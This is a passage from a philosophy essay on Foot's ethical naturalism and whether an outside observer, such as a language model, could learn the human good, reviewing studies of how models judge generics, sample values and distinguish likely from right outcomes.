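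A range doesn't help when people disagree about whether something is a virtue or a vice. Hursthouse discusses the impartial benevolence that the philosopher Peter Singer recommends, which gives no special weight to one's own species. She suggests, with some hesitation, that it is not a virtue, because it would probably serve the continuance of our species and the functioning of our groups less well than ordinary benevolence does. An observer could investigate whether it would, but if Singer is right, finding that it serves those ends less well would only show that Hursthouse's ends are too narrow.

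The ends can also conflict. Bernard Williams thought that evolution had left humans with a jumble of powers and instincts, and that there may be no way of life in which they all fit together. Human history can look like good evidence for this. Settegast reports that Hursthouse replied that history can't decide the question, because we read it in light of what we already believe about human life. Hursthouse also argued that there would be no point in thinking about how to live if nobody could live well. Her reply may give people a good reason to keep hoping, but it gives an observer no evidence that the ends fit together, and no way to rank them when they don't.

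The four ends limit what an observer could count as a virtue. A disposition to let one's children starve fails on almost any way of weighing those ends. But for many other traits, the ends leave several candidates, and someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

### When the animal has reasons

Hursthouse supplies those grounds when she says that the characteristic human way of living is "a rational way", by which she means "any way that we can rightly see as good". Unlike wolves, humans have no single way of feeding themselves or raising children. She accepts that very few people may live in a rational way.

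Copp and Sobel think this makes the theory almost empty. On this theory, a deer ought to be swift, but a human being ought to do whatever there is reason to do. They also raise the example of Singer. If the four ends show that his impartial benevolence is not a virtue, then nature determines how humans should live, which Hursthouse denies. If they do not, the purpose of the comparison with animals is unclear.

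Settegast replies that the four ends are the background against which something makes sense as a reason at all, not extra premises from which people work out what to do. "He is going through a difficult time" makes sense as a reason for kindness because human beings suffer and depend on one another. Hacker-Wright, one of Foot's defenders, makes a similar point in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on her. He says that nature sets standards for our reasoning but does not directly determine what we should do, and that reasoning that ignored what human beings need would not be good human reasoning.

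This makes the theory less empty than Copp and Sobel suggest. An observer who knew what people need could recognise some reasoning as bad. But two people who both take human needs seriously can still disagree about what to do, and Hacker-Wright's reply gives us no way to settle their disagreement except by thinking about their reasons.

Jordan accepts that Foot ends up with a standard that does not come from how humans typically behave, but argues that this is not the fatal weakness Woodcock takes it to be. Jordan may be right about Foot, who was not trying to learn about humans by watching them. It is a bigger problem for an outside observer who is trying to learn what is good for humans that way.

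Copp and Sobel also ask why belonging to a species should matter morally. In *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, Hlobil and Nieswandt argue that Foot never claimed anyone has an obligation to be a good human being. The outside observer can leave this dispute aside, since it only wants to know what a good human being is.

Suppose it had a perfect record of everything people have done and said. It could find out what human activities are for, as the naturalist did with hunting. Perhaps with some help from surveys of human flourishing, it could work out which traits help people survive, raise children, enjoy their lives and live together, and under what conditions. It could rule out traits that help with none of these. It could learn what people treat as reasons, and predict quite accurately what will motivate them.

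An outside naturalist could observe what people treat as reasons but could not yet tell which of these really are reasons. Imagine a valley with no courts, where families deter murder by avenging it. The observer finds that families known to take revenge lose fewer members, and that almost everyone in the valley regards a brother's murder as a reason to kill one of the murderer's relatives. One man refuses to kill the murderer's cousin, saying that the cousin has done nothing wrong. Judged as the observer would judge a wolf, he looks like one that hangs back from the hunt, because the practice protects him and he doesn't contribute to it. Unlike the wolf, he has given an argument, so the observer can't classify his refusal as a defect or as an improvement on his neighbours' behaviour without deciding whether the argument is good. More records could show, for example, whether other valleys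 gave up revenge and stayed safe, but they would not show whether the cousin's innocence matters.

The naturalist described how wolves live before judging any individual wolf, but with humans it has to start evaluating before it has finished describing how they live. On Levy's reading of Foot, something is a reason for action if "humans recognise this as a reason" is a true natural-historical judgment with the right kind of function. The naturalist therefore has to think about whether a murder is a reason to kill the murderer's cousin before it can tell whether "humans recognise a murder as a reason to kill the murderer's cousin" belongs in the natural history of human beings or only describes a mistake common in one valley.

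An outsider that can reason might see that the cousin's innocence counts against killing him, just as it might see that an argument in geometry is valid. But it would then be relying on its own judgment about reasons, which the naturalist never had to do when studying wolves. Hursthouse thinks people test such judgments against the rest of the moral outlook they grew up with, and an outsider did not grow up with one.

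## Can a learner from text tell what is characteristic of a kind from what is common?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of writing. This seems a good way to learn what is common, or at least what people commonly write. But Thompson's judgments about life forms are not about what is common, so a model that had learned only frequencies could not give the natural history of the duck. Psychologists and computer scientists have used generic sentences, mostly about animals and everyday objects, to test whether people and models distinguish what is characteristic of a kind from what is common.

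### Wings and passengers

"Airplanes have wings" and "airplanes carry passengers" are both true and have the same grammar. In a series of papers beginning in 2006, the psychologist Sandeep Prasada and colleagues argued that people understand them differently. Having wings is a principled property of airplanes, one they have because of the kind of thing they are, while carrying passengers is a statistical property, one that is merely common among them.

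Prasada's group argued that nobody could learn to distinguish what is characteristic of a kind from what is common by association, or noticing which things or words tend to go together. "Dogs wear collars" links dogs with collars just as "dogs bark" links them with barking, and the form of the sentences doesn't show which property is characteristic. On their view, people must be sensitive to the distinction before they learn anything about dogs. Prasada later doubted that an associative system could even represent it.

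Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*. They wrote 208 generics and asked 84 English speakers in the United States how true each one was, from -3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9 on average, and "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" scored 2.6. The score for having passengers fell from 1.8 to 0.6 when the sentence began with "because they are airplanes".

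Principled properties tend to be more common than statistical ones, so someone could sort most of the sentences correctly by frequency alone. Hu and colleagues therefore also asked about prevalence, or how likely a member of the kind is to have the property. When they controlled for it, the "because" ratings still separated the two types of property almost as well.

They then tested six language models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT and GPT-2. These models represent words as long lists of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar the numbers for "airplanes" were to those for "have wings" or "have passengers". By this measure, principled properties were more similar to their kinds than statistical ones were. But this difference largely disappeared once they controlled for prevalence, as one would expect from Prasada's argument.

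Because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could answer questions, Hu and colleagues gave them the same rating task as the human participants, 15 times for each sentence. With prevalence controlled, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated the two types of property (p = 0.04), while GPT-4's separated them clearly (p < 0.00001). For each item, such as dogs or trumpets, the researchers also calculated the difference between how people treated its principled property and its statistical property, and did the same for each model. The correlation between the models' differences and people's was 0.21 to 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

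Hu and colleagues first presented this work in 2024, and all eight models are now outdated. GPT-4's success is still a counterexample to the claim that a system trained on text could never learn the distinction, but it is weaker evidence about how a model learns it. The researchers measured similarity in the older models but asked the newer ones questions, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to answer questions, and did not disclose its training data.

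Prasada's argument has a gap because the text around a sentence may distinguish what is characteristic of a kind from what is common, even though the sentence alone does not. People explain what wings do for an airplane and what happens when one breaks off, but they don't treat an airplane without passengers as defective. A learner that picked up such explanations would have more evidence than how often "airplane" and "wings" occur together.

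### Ducks and car radios

In October 2026, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, published a much more detailed study of twelve models. Six were fairly small models that anyone can download. The newest were two reasoning models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. The main test used 84 sentences from Prasada's own experiments, 64 of which attribute a property to a kind. For those 64, Ryu and colleagues had found in 2022 that people's judgments roughly follow a formula:

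A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from -3 to +3, and P is prevalence, from 0 to 100. C is cue validity, which is how strongly the property suggests that something belongs to the kind, also from -3 to +3. A mane is good evidence that an animal is a lion, while being male is not. This difference helps to explain why people accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes.

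The last term of the formula makes prevalence matter less when a property is distinctive. Raising prevalence from 10 to 90 raises acceptability from about 0.7 to 2.3 if C is 2, and from about -2.5 to 1.5 if C is -1. People can therefore accept "mosquitoes carry malaria" even though few mosquitoes do.

Both quantities in this formula measure frequency, so a model could follow it without any idea of what is characteristic of a kind. The twelve models' ratings broadly followed the formula, but less closely than people's did. Prevalence and cue validity explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings, but only 3–42% of the variation in a model's, depending on the model. Both people and models accepted "ducks lay eggs" more readily than the formula predicts.

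To find what was missing, Abassy and colleagues also asked the models to rate whether a property is characteristic of the kind and how striking it is, meaning how alarming or noteworthy. For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained 3–24% of the variation in which sentences they accepted. Adding the two new ratings raised this to 33–50%, and nearly all of the improvement came from characteristicness. For example, most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do. They rated being right-handed as common among Canadians but not characteristic of them.

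Strikingness made almost no difference. The models recognised that carrying malaria is a striking property, but were no readier to accept the sentence because of it. This conflicts with Leslie's suggestion that people accept generics about dangers on little evidence, although Abassy and colleagues cite newer work that found this effect in people only at intermediate prevalence. The models' neglect of strikingness matters little for natural history, since its purpose is not to identify dangers to humans.

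Most characteristic properties are also common, so a model that only tracks how common a property is might seem to recognise what is characteristic. The hardest comparison in the study is between sentences like "ducks lay eggs" and "cars have radios". People estimated that properties of the egg-laying type hold for 69% of a kind's members on average, and those of the radio type for 74%, so a model that went by frequency should rate the radio type as more characteristic. Seven of the twelve models rated the egg-laying type as more characteristic, even when the researchers controlled for each model's own estimates of prevalence. The two reasoning models did so by more than three points on a scale from -3 to +3.

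The other five models showed no significant difference. Two models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) passed, while a Llama model with 70 billion did not, so size does not explain which models passed. There were only twelve sentences of each type, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

When the researchers asked about characteristicness, they explained that it means the kind is disposed to have the property, whether or not every member does. So the ratings show only that many models can apply the distinction once someone has explained it. The link with acceptance is better evidence that models use the distinction unprompted, because nobody had mentioned it to them when they rated how acceptable a sentence was.

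The researchers could also alter the internal activity of the six smaller models. In each model, they found a direction in the activity that tracked its ratings of characteristicness, and shifted the activity that way while the model read a question about whether a sentence was acceptable. The acceptability rating rose in all six. When they limited the shifts to the size of the differences between real sentences, it rose in five, by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that characteristicness affects the judgment and doesn't just accompany it, but the effect is modest and nobody has repeated the test on the larger models.

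The best predictor of whether a model accepted a generic was whether it rated the sentence as factually accurate, and the other factors influenced acceptance mostly through that rating. This finding is less informative than it seems, because it doesn't explain why "ducks lay eggs" counts as accurate when most ducks lay none, which is what philosophers want to know.

### Averages and ideals

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* that language models' answers reflect both what is common and what is ideal. When someone asks a model for a sample, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day, they think its answer shifts from the average towards what the model treats as ideal. If this is right, a model's description of how humans live might make them seem somewhat better than they are.

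The psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues had found this tendency in people. Sivaprasad and colleagues gave GPT-4 questions from that study and compared the averages, ideals and samples it gave for 36 categories. Some of its results look very odd beside the human ones.

| | People: average | People: ideal | People: sample | GPT-4: average | GPT-4: ideal | GPT-4: sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
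| Hours of sleep a night | 6.7 | 7.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Calories a day | 2,226 | 1,900 | 1,859 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.7 |
| Phone checks a day | 28.6 | 7.7 | 16.6 | 79.4 | 22.2 | 3.6 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 33.0 | 2.2 | 19.5 | 67.3 | 0 | 3.4 |

GPT-4's sample for daily calories was 3.7, which nobody lives on or thinks ideal. In 28 of the 36 categories, its sample was between 2.4 and 4.6, whatever the question was about. When the researchers removed the randomness from its answers and used a list of 40 categories, every sample was between 2 and 4.

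These samples do not support the conclusion. In 30 of the 36 categories the ideal is lower than the average, because the questions are mostly about things people want less of, such as lies, parking tickets and drunk driving. Any tendency to give small numbers will therefore look like a tendency towards the ideal. GPT-4's sample falls on the ideal side of its average in 24 categories, fewer than the 26 for a program that always answered "3".

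The wording may also have contributed. The listed question about averages asks how many hours of television a person "watches", whereas the sampling question and the question about ideals both ask for the number of hours "for a person to watch". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a more general explanation, tracing such failures to a defect in how models draw single values after being trained to follow instructions. GPT-4's sensible estimate of average calories, followed by a sample of 3.7, would fit this explanation well.

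Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 concepts. GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side of the average for 304 of the 444 concepts that could be scored. The published version of the paper, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), keeps the general conclusion. But the 500 concepts include many of the same questions, so a preference for small numbers could also explain part of this result.

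Their experiment with an invented hobby called "glubbing" is better designed. They showed GPT-4 the weekly hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, with a grade next to each number. GPT-4 always reported the average correctly. Its samples averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better grades and 36.5 when fewer hours did. They stayed close to the average when the best grades went to people near the middle or when there were no grades. Because glubbing is invented, GPT-4 had no prior data about it, so the grades and the medical advice that came with them must have shifted its answers.

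Not every model behaved this way. Mixtral's samples rose slightly above the average even when fewer hours were better. So some models are pulled towards an ideal under some conditions, but the 36 categories are poor evidence that this pull shapes what they report about human life.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate descriptions of grandmothers, teachers, dogs, hospitals and other things. It scored each from 0 to 7 for how average it was, how ideal it was, and how good an example of its kind it was. A grandmother who bakes delicious cookies, knits beautiful sweaters and gives wonderful advice scored 5.5 for average, 7 for ideal and 7 as an example. A 55-year-old grandmother who goes to casinos and rock concerts and plays sports with her grandchildren scored only 4.5 as an example.

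An ideal can depart from the average without being mistaken, as Thompson's natural histories do. But on Foot's theory, a standard for human beings has to come from what humans need. Children may well need grandparents who love them, but they don't need grandparents who knit. A model that takes its ideals from text can pick up stereotypes, such as the knitting grandparent, along with the needs.

### Likely and right

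Asking for a sample leaves it unclear whether the answer should be typical or good. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, November 2026) removes this ambiguity with a benchmark of 697 scenarios in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications who differ in race, gender, class or age. The researchers asked six models who was likely to do better, and separately who should.

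Discrimination is common, so a model might reasonably predict that one candidate will do better but answer that neither should. The benchmark's main score is the gap between how often a model treats the candidates equally when asked what should happen and how often it does so when asked what is likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored +0.52, so both clearly answered the two questions differently. GPT-5.5 scored -0.14, and about zero when the researchers removed the instruction to choose one candidate.

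GPT-5.5 may still know that discrimination is common. The scoring counts a refusal to distinguish between the candidates as equal treatment, so a model that is reluctant to predict discrimination gets the same score as one that doesn't expect any. The scores are also sensitive to wording. In a simplified version of the questions, removing a single word could change a model's average score by as much as 0.46. When Bhargava and colleagues made the models choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first.

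Still, some models can evidently distinguish what usually happens from what ought to happen, at least when asked about each separately. The benchmark doesn't test whether they could work out for themselves what ought to happen. The researchers chose equal treatment as the right answer and acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate instead.

### From ducks to promises

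Neither Hu and colleagues nor Abassy and colleagues report results for generics about human virtue, such as "humans keep promises". Their examples about people mostly concern particular groups, such as "professors are absent-minded" and "engineers are male". Each of the twelve models in the 2026 study, on average, rejected generalisations about people more firmly than the formula predicts, even when it agreed that most engineers are male. People show the same tendency, perhaps because they know many exceptions or want to avoid stereotypes. The models' success with generics about ducks may therefore not carry over to generics about humans.

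Recognising what is characteristic of a kind is also only part of recognising what is good for it. Humans grow frail in old age because they are human, but frailty is not good for them. Airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but they have no life form. To test for Thompson's kind of judgment, a researcher would have to ask about defects, such as whether something is wrong with a drake that lays no eggs, or with an adult female duck that never lays any. None of these experiments included such questions.

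The "because" test could even give the wrong answer about promises. People might say both "humans keep promises" and "humans break promises." But they excuse someone who breaks a promise by saying that he is only human, and nobody says this of someone who keeps one. A learner that relied on such phrases might conclude that breaking promises is the principled property.

A language model could do better by tracking what people apologise for. People apologise for breaking promises and resent it when others break them, but they hardly ever apologise for keeping them. This difference holds however many promises people break. A model could learn it from letters, novels and court records, and so learn that people treat a broken promise as a failure. It could probably also learn why, since people who were let down often explain what they had been relying on.

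For ducks, a learner can check such a pattern against the undisputed fact that without eggs there would soon be no ducks. A similar check doesn't settle whether keeping promises is characteristic of humans, because human life goes on despite many broken promises. In the valley where families avenge their dead, a man who spares the murderer's cousin may well have to apologise to his own brothers, so an apology may reflect only local custom.

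## Do humans know their own life form from the inside?

Someone who has promised to meet a friend at six thinks "I said I'd be there" and sets off. People rarely find out that they should keep a promise by studying how often others keep theirs, or what others apologise for. Several philosophers in Foot's tradition start from Anscombe's account of how people know their own actions, and conclude that humans know their own life form differently from how they know the wolf's, and that an outside observer would lack this knowledge.

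### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know some things about themselves without observation. They can normally tell whether their knees are bent without looking, and they usually know what they are doing just as immediately. In one of her examples, a man is asked what he is doing and replies, "Opening the window." He answers without watching his arms to work out where they are heading. But his answer is about the window as well as his intentions, and it counts as knowledge only if the window is opening.

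Richard Moran, in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2004), thinks the knee is a misleading example because a man's awareness that his knee is bent does nothing to bend it. But his knowledge that he is opening a window helps make his movements an act of opening it, and Anscombe calls such knowledge "the cause of what it understands". Practical self-knowledge is the knowledge of what it is doing, or of what it is, that an agent has through acting and reasoning rather than through observing itself.

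Anscombe compared this knowledge to a shopping list. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Intention* explains that a detective who follows the shopper might write a list of the same goods. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, he corrects the list. But if the shopper has butter on his list and has picked up margarine, he has to change what is in the basket.

People can lose this kind of knowledge. David Velleman imagines a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly has no idea what he is doing. Moran points out that the man can still make many true statements about himself and his surroundings. None of them restores the ability he had a minute earlier to simply say what he was doing.

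### The umbrella jelly

Thompson extended this idea from actions to life forms in *Apprehending Human Form* (2004). Many moral philosophers would rather talk about persons or rational agents than about human beings, because they fear that basing ethics on human beings will turn it into a branch of biology. Thompson thinks this fear rests on "an exaggerated empiricism", the assumption that all knowledge of a life form comes from observing it. He aims only to remove this objection to Foot's kind of theory and offers no positive argument for the theory itself.

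His opening case might seem to favour the empiricists. A naturalist finds what looks like a deformed specimen of a familiar jellyfish, with a misshapen bell and too few tentacles. He then finds several more with the same peculiarities and realises that they are mostly healthy members of an unknown species, the umbrella jelly. He can now write a monograph on how it lives.

The discovery is empirical, but Shortt points out, in a 2018 dissertation that follows Thompson's essay closely, that it changed how the naturalist judged the animals. He stopped thinking that any tentacles were missing, although the animals had the same number as before. A jellyfish of the familiar species with that number would still be missing some.

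This supports Thompson's first premise, that describing an individual as a living thing already relies on an idea of its life form. He illustrates the premise with a plankton-eating shark, and elsewhere compares such a description to stealing a base, which a person can do only in a game of baseball.

Thompson's second premise is that people do not get the concept of a life form from observation. Ferns, slime moulds, tarantulas and humans have very little visible in common, yet people make the same kinds of judgment about all of them. Thompson concludes that this way of thinking is "somehow carried into the scene". *Reading for August* (2016), an online reading group that quotes the essay at length, includes some good objections. One reader asked whether the same judgments would also fit stars. They fit only partly, because stars form and burn out in typical ways, but nothing is wrong with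 a star that burns out early. The harder objection to answer is another reader's point that people also apply the concept of a mammal to animals they have never seen before, although they learned that concept from experience.

Even if Thompson is right about the concept of a life form, an outside observer could have the same concept. In *Natural Goodness*, Foot imagines intelligent Martians who don't think in terms of good and bad. They land in a rain forest, knowing nothing of humans, and discover that a special kind of statement fits the plants and animals there. Eventually they talk about these living things as humans do.

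The premises that could exclude a non-human inquirer concern the first person. Believing and acting are things a living human being does, just as digesting is, so describing them also relies on an idea of the human life form. Each person can think about one living human being simply by thinking "I", without first picking it out by observation. So a woman who knows, without watching herself, that she is opening a window already has some grasp of the human life form that she did not get by watching humans.

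Thompson refers to David Kaplan's work on demonstratives, words such as "I" and "here" whose reference depends on who uses them and where. Kaplan imagined seeing the reflection in a window of a man whose trousers appear to be on fire. The thoughts "his trousers are on fire" and "my trousers are on fire" may be about the same man, but only the second would make him run for water. Thompson holds that humans also have a first-person way of thinking about their life form, roughly as "the life form I bear".

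He concludes that humans have "some general substantive knowledge of the human life form" that does not rest on observing members of their kind. Much of this knowledge is moral. Someone who knows what it is rational to do has implicit knowledge of how human practical reason works when it is in good order. A person can think "I promised, so I must go" without having any opinion about the human species, just as someone can speak fluently without having any opinion about grammar.

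The comparison with "I" does not establish this conclusion. Kaplan also described a kidnapped heiress locked in the boot of a car, who can think about what it is like "here" without knowing where she is. Similarly, a person can think of "the life form I bear" without knowing what it requires. To learn that, she has to rely on the way she reasons, and other people who reason just as confidently may disagree with her. In the valley where families avenge their dead, almost everyone feels directly that a brother's murder is a reason to kill. That feeling is the same whether it reflects how human practical reason works or only how people in the valley have learned to think.

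Shortt's complaint is different: someone might know without observation that humans keep promises and still treat this as one more fact about a species that happens to be his own. Shortt suggests that the first-person perspective gives people something more like a problem than a set of facts. They have to work out how to live as human beings, and whatever they do on purpose is part of an answer. They also develop and dispute a shared understanding of what a human being is. This fits the valley better, because the man who spares the cousin and the brothers who condemn him are giving rival answers to the same problem. But if part of this understanding is public, an outsider can study it.

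### Virtue as a way of knowing

Lott gives a reason to trust some of these answers more than others. In a paper in the *MacIntyre Conference Proceedings* (2009), he asks how a human upbringing could give anyone a true conception of the human good, rather than just any conception. He answers that the virtues give people a true one. He draws on Anscombe's idea of connatural knowledge, which people have through a virtue rather than "out of a certain sharpness of intelligence".

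Lott gives the example of a just woman who owes Sam money. The debt is due and she can afford it, so she pays. A merely clever man in her position may also know that paying would be just, but he knows it because he has learned how people use the word "unjust" by observing them, and he pays because they shun those who don't. Both could explain that it would be unjust to change one's phone number to avoid Sam, but only she knows this by seeing the debt as a reason to pay.

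Lott then argues that the virtues are excellences of human beings as such, so a woman who knows through justice what she ought to do also knows how a human being ought to act. Knowing this is knowing what it is to live well as a human, which Lott equates with knowing the human life form. An oak can be a good oak without any conception of what is good for oaks, but having a conception of how to live is part of human life. For Lott, a person with no grasp of the human good would therefore be defective, whereas a person who knows nothing about oaks would not be.

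Lott accepts that an alien anthropologist could learn, by observing humans, which actions they consider just. Bruce Ballard, who commented on the paper at the conference, asked whether a clever person could go further and know the human life form itself. A novelist with no great virtue may describe good people in more detail than most good people could. Ballard suggested replying, on Lott's behalf, that nobody would have formed the concept of justice without just people, that the clever person has to learn from watching just people, and that even the best observer will miss subtleties that an experienced insider notices.

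The first two replies show that the clever person depends on the virtuous, but someone can depend on others and still have knowledge, as historians do when they learn about a battle from people who were there. The third reply concerns how much an observer misses, which is a matter of degree. To find out, we would have to compare the observer's judgments with those of good people in cases new to both.

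A more serious weakness of the clever man, as Lott describes him, is that he follows opinion. In the valley he would learn that people consider it just to kill the murderer's cousin, and he would have no grounds to disagree. A just person there would know that the killing is unjust. But Lott attributes this knowledge to virtuous people, not to humans in general, and a neighbour who is wrong about revenge may feel just as sure. Any inquirer, human or not, has to work out who is virtuous before learning from them.

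In the published version, *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* (2012), Lott compares the virtuous person's understanding to a craftsperson's know-how. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't imply that only the craftsperson can have the knowledge. A potter can feel that the wall of a bowl is too thin, but an engineer can learn the same thing with a gauge, and a collector who has never touched clay may judge the finished bowl better than the potter.

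### Lives that understand themselves

Settegast's 2019 review of the collection *Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue* summarises an essay by Matthias Haase, who thinks that self-understanding makes human life different in kind. Other living things act in accordance with their life form, whereas humans act from an understanding of theirs. Haase thinks reason transforms humans' animal capacities rather than just adding another capacity to them. For example, humans fast, say grace and give up meat, so an observer could not describe how they eat without considering what they think about food. This makes observation harder, although people are usually willing to explain practices such as fasting.

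In the same collection, Jennifer Frey tries to specify what people understand about their life form. Following Thomas Aquinas, she says that practical reason starts from very general ends such as health, family, friendship and virtue, and that someone who doubted these ends could no longer make sense of practical thought. She calls such thought "practical self-knowledge of human form". But an outsider could quickly copy this list, and would then have to work out what friendship requires when a friend asks for a loan he won't repay. Humans have to work this out too, even though they have known from the inside all their lives that friendship is good.

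In *Non-Natural Goodness* (2024), Sebastian Rödl denies that what people know in acting well is a natural goodness. He accepts that humans eat, breed and die, but he finds it unconvincing to argue from this that human life is a natural life. Chemical reactions take place when a cell divides, and in his view that does not make life a chemical process either.

Rödl also describes what practical thought would be like if it were only an animal's awareness of its own life. His cat Charly treats a fly as nothing and crushes it. In his reading of Thomas Hobbes, each person regards everything, including other people, as a possible means to his own preservation, much as Charly regards the fly. Such a person would know his own life from the inside but know nothing about justice. For Rödl, the good that people know in practical thought is justice and love, and neither belongs to a natural life.

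If Rödl is right, an outsider could not gain moral knowledge by studying humans as a natural species. But being human would not explain the insider's moral knowledge either, and Rödl's argument gives no obvious reason why a rational being of another kind could not have it. Haase also thinks that humans may be only one species of self-conscious life among others.

Kieran Setiya ties moral knowledge much more closely to human nature in *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012). According to Kurth's 2013 review, the book answers three sceptical worries, about moral disagreement, about whether people form moral beliefs reliably, and about whether their true moral beliefs are true only by accident. A stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it. Similarly, someone brought up to believe that cruelty is wrong may be right only by luck, if what makes it wrong has no connection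 with how people come to believe it.

Setiya responds by giving up the independence of moral facts from moral beliefs. In the words of the publisher's summary of the book, the facts can be "bound to us through the natural history of human life". He need not predict that everyone will agree, because "humans come to know right from wrong" could be true in the way that "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, even if many people never do. In *Practical Knowledge*, a collection of his essays, Setiya also argues that ethics cannot be grounded in rational agency as such. If it could, any rational inquirer might work out ethics by thinking about what it is to act for reasons.

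On Setiya's view, if an outsider relied only on its own moral sense, any true beliefs it had about the human good would be true by accident, because nothing in its nature would connect its beliefs with that good. This problem would be much smaller if it learned from humans who know what the human good is, just as a watch set by a working clock is not right by accident.

### One fact, two ways of knowing it

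Thompson and Lott give reasons to think that humans know something about their life form from within, but it does not follow that only humans can know it. Anscombe's examples suggest that there can be "two different knowledges of exactly the same thing", though she was puzzled about how. In one, a witness in court has to say what a man was doing. The witness will usually choose, from "the immense variety of true statements" available, what the man himself would have said. If a neighbour sees a man opening his window, both know that he is opening it, but the man knows it without looking.

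An observer sometimes knows more about what a person is doing than that person does. Anscombe held, as Xu explains in a thesis on her, that anyone who is intentionally doing something knows that he is doing it. Donald Davidson gave a well-known counterexample, in which a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be intentionally making all ten without being at all sure that the marks reach the last sheet. An observer who lifted the corner of the tenth sheet would know before he did.

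A person's authority about his own action is also hard to extend to a life form. The man at the window makes it true that he is opening it, and if he changes his mind, the neighbour can no longer see him doing it. But no individual makes it true that humans need to rely on promises. On Thompson's view, the way humans reason helps to make it true, but an individual can still be wrong about it, as a speaker can be wrong about English grammar.

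The claim that outsiders lack this knowledge can take two forms. On the strong thesis, an outsider cannot have the concept of the human that moral knowledge requires, so it doesn't understand its own statement that humans need justice. On the weak thesis, an outsider can have the concept and know that humans need justice, but only by relying on humans who know it from the inside.

Thompson's wording doesn't support the strong thesis. He says that the concept *human*, "as we human beings have it", does not come from observation, which leaves open that others could have it in another way. Kaplan's example of a man who sees his own burning trousers in a reflection also counts against the thesis. A passer-by can't think "my trousers are on fire" about that man, but he can know that the man's trousers are on fire and tell him.

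A defender of the strong thesis could reply that nobody understands what a reason is without taking some things as reasons. That is plausible, but an outsider that draws conclusions from evidence does take some things as reasons, even if promises are not among them. Lott also allows that his clever man knows which actions are just, though the man doesn't take a debt as a reason to pay. The defender would have to show that someone who isn't bound by "humans ought to keep their promises" cannot grasp what it means, and none of these arguments shows that.

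The weak thesis is more plausible, but second-hand knowledge can be very good. When a man tells his wife that he is going to Leeds tomorrow, he knows it because he has decided to go, and she knows it because he told her. Thompson compares the study of a life form with the work of a linguist, who states in sentences what her informants know by being able to speak. Even if she has a bad accent, she can write down a rule that fluent speakers follow but could not have stated. The comparison also suggests a reply to Schwartz, who doubts that humans can give a reasonably comprehensive account of human nature. Most people speak their own language well even though they could not write a grammar of it.

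Testimony can also show an observer where people have gone wrong by their own standards. If Anscombe's detective looks only at the basket, he will record margarine as something the man meant to buy. If he finds a shopping list that says butter, or hears the man swear while unpacking, he will know it was a mistake. An AI that has read people's letters, confessions and arguments has similar evidence about a great many people.

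The lists conflict, as they would in the valley. A linguist whose informants disagreed could record two dialects, each correct for its own speakers. If Thompson is right, the observer cannot do that, because the brothers and the man who spares the cousin share one life form, and at least one side is mistaken about what it requires. Each of them knows from the inside what he takes to be a reason, but neither they nor the observer can tell from this who is mistaken.

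## Would a rational being of another kind have different virtues?

In *The Representation of Life*, Michael Thompson explains Foot's view of practical reason, the capacity to act on thoughts about what to do, by comparing it to sight. A house cat with healthy eyes can't see a tomato ripen, but a human who couldn't see it would be colour-blind. If practical reason is like sight in this way, its standards depend on the kind of animal that has it. Other reasoning animals might then have other forms of practical reason, and what is irrational in a human might be sound in one of them.

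Thompson thinks that any animal with practical reason must be able to think about means, doing one thing because it is a way of doing another. Some species might reason only about means or their own advantage. Callicles, a character in Plato's *Gorgias*, argues that justice tames people who are naturally strong, and there might even be a species about which he is right. Thompson isn't sure that all these species are coherent possibilities, but he thinks Foot has to allow for them. Her claim that justice is a virtue is about humans, and her evidence is how humans think. For example, people call each other's choices unreasonable without first asking what the other person wanted.

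Keeping promises is an example of a virtue that could depend on the species. Humans need promises to bind one another, but animals that could read one another's intentions and fix them in advance might not. An animal of that kind might never keep its word and still lack nothing it needed.

Immanuel Kant held that one moral law binds every rational being, whatever its species. On his view, a Martian that can work out how to repair its ship already has a duty to respect other rational beings, even if the thought has never occurred to it. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, compares the scope of this law to that of the laws of physics. He finds such a law hard to believe in, because Martians and humans would have evolved separately, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if both came under the same law. Kant can avoid the coincidence only by supposing that a single source is at work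 in all rational beings. Thompson admits that his only objection to this is "a mild naturalism".

Kantians can take biology into account. In *Moral Natural Norms*, Deligiorgi (2019) discusses Foot and Thompson from a Kantian perspective and agrees that it would be odd for a moral philosophy to ignore the fact that humans are living beings who can be injured and heal. A Kantian can also accept that duties vary between species, since nobody could have a duty not to bruise a creature that can't be bruised. Kantians disagree with Foot about whether a rational being could reason perfectly well and still see no reason to respect anyone else.

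### Mutants, aliens and the Red Dragon

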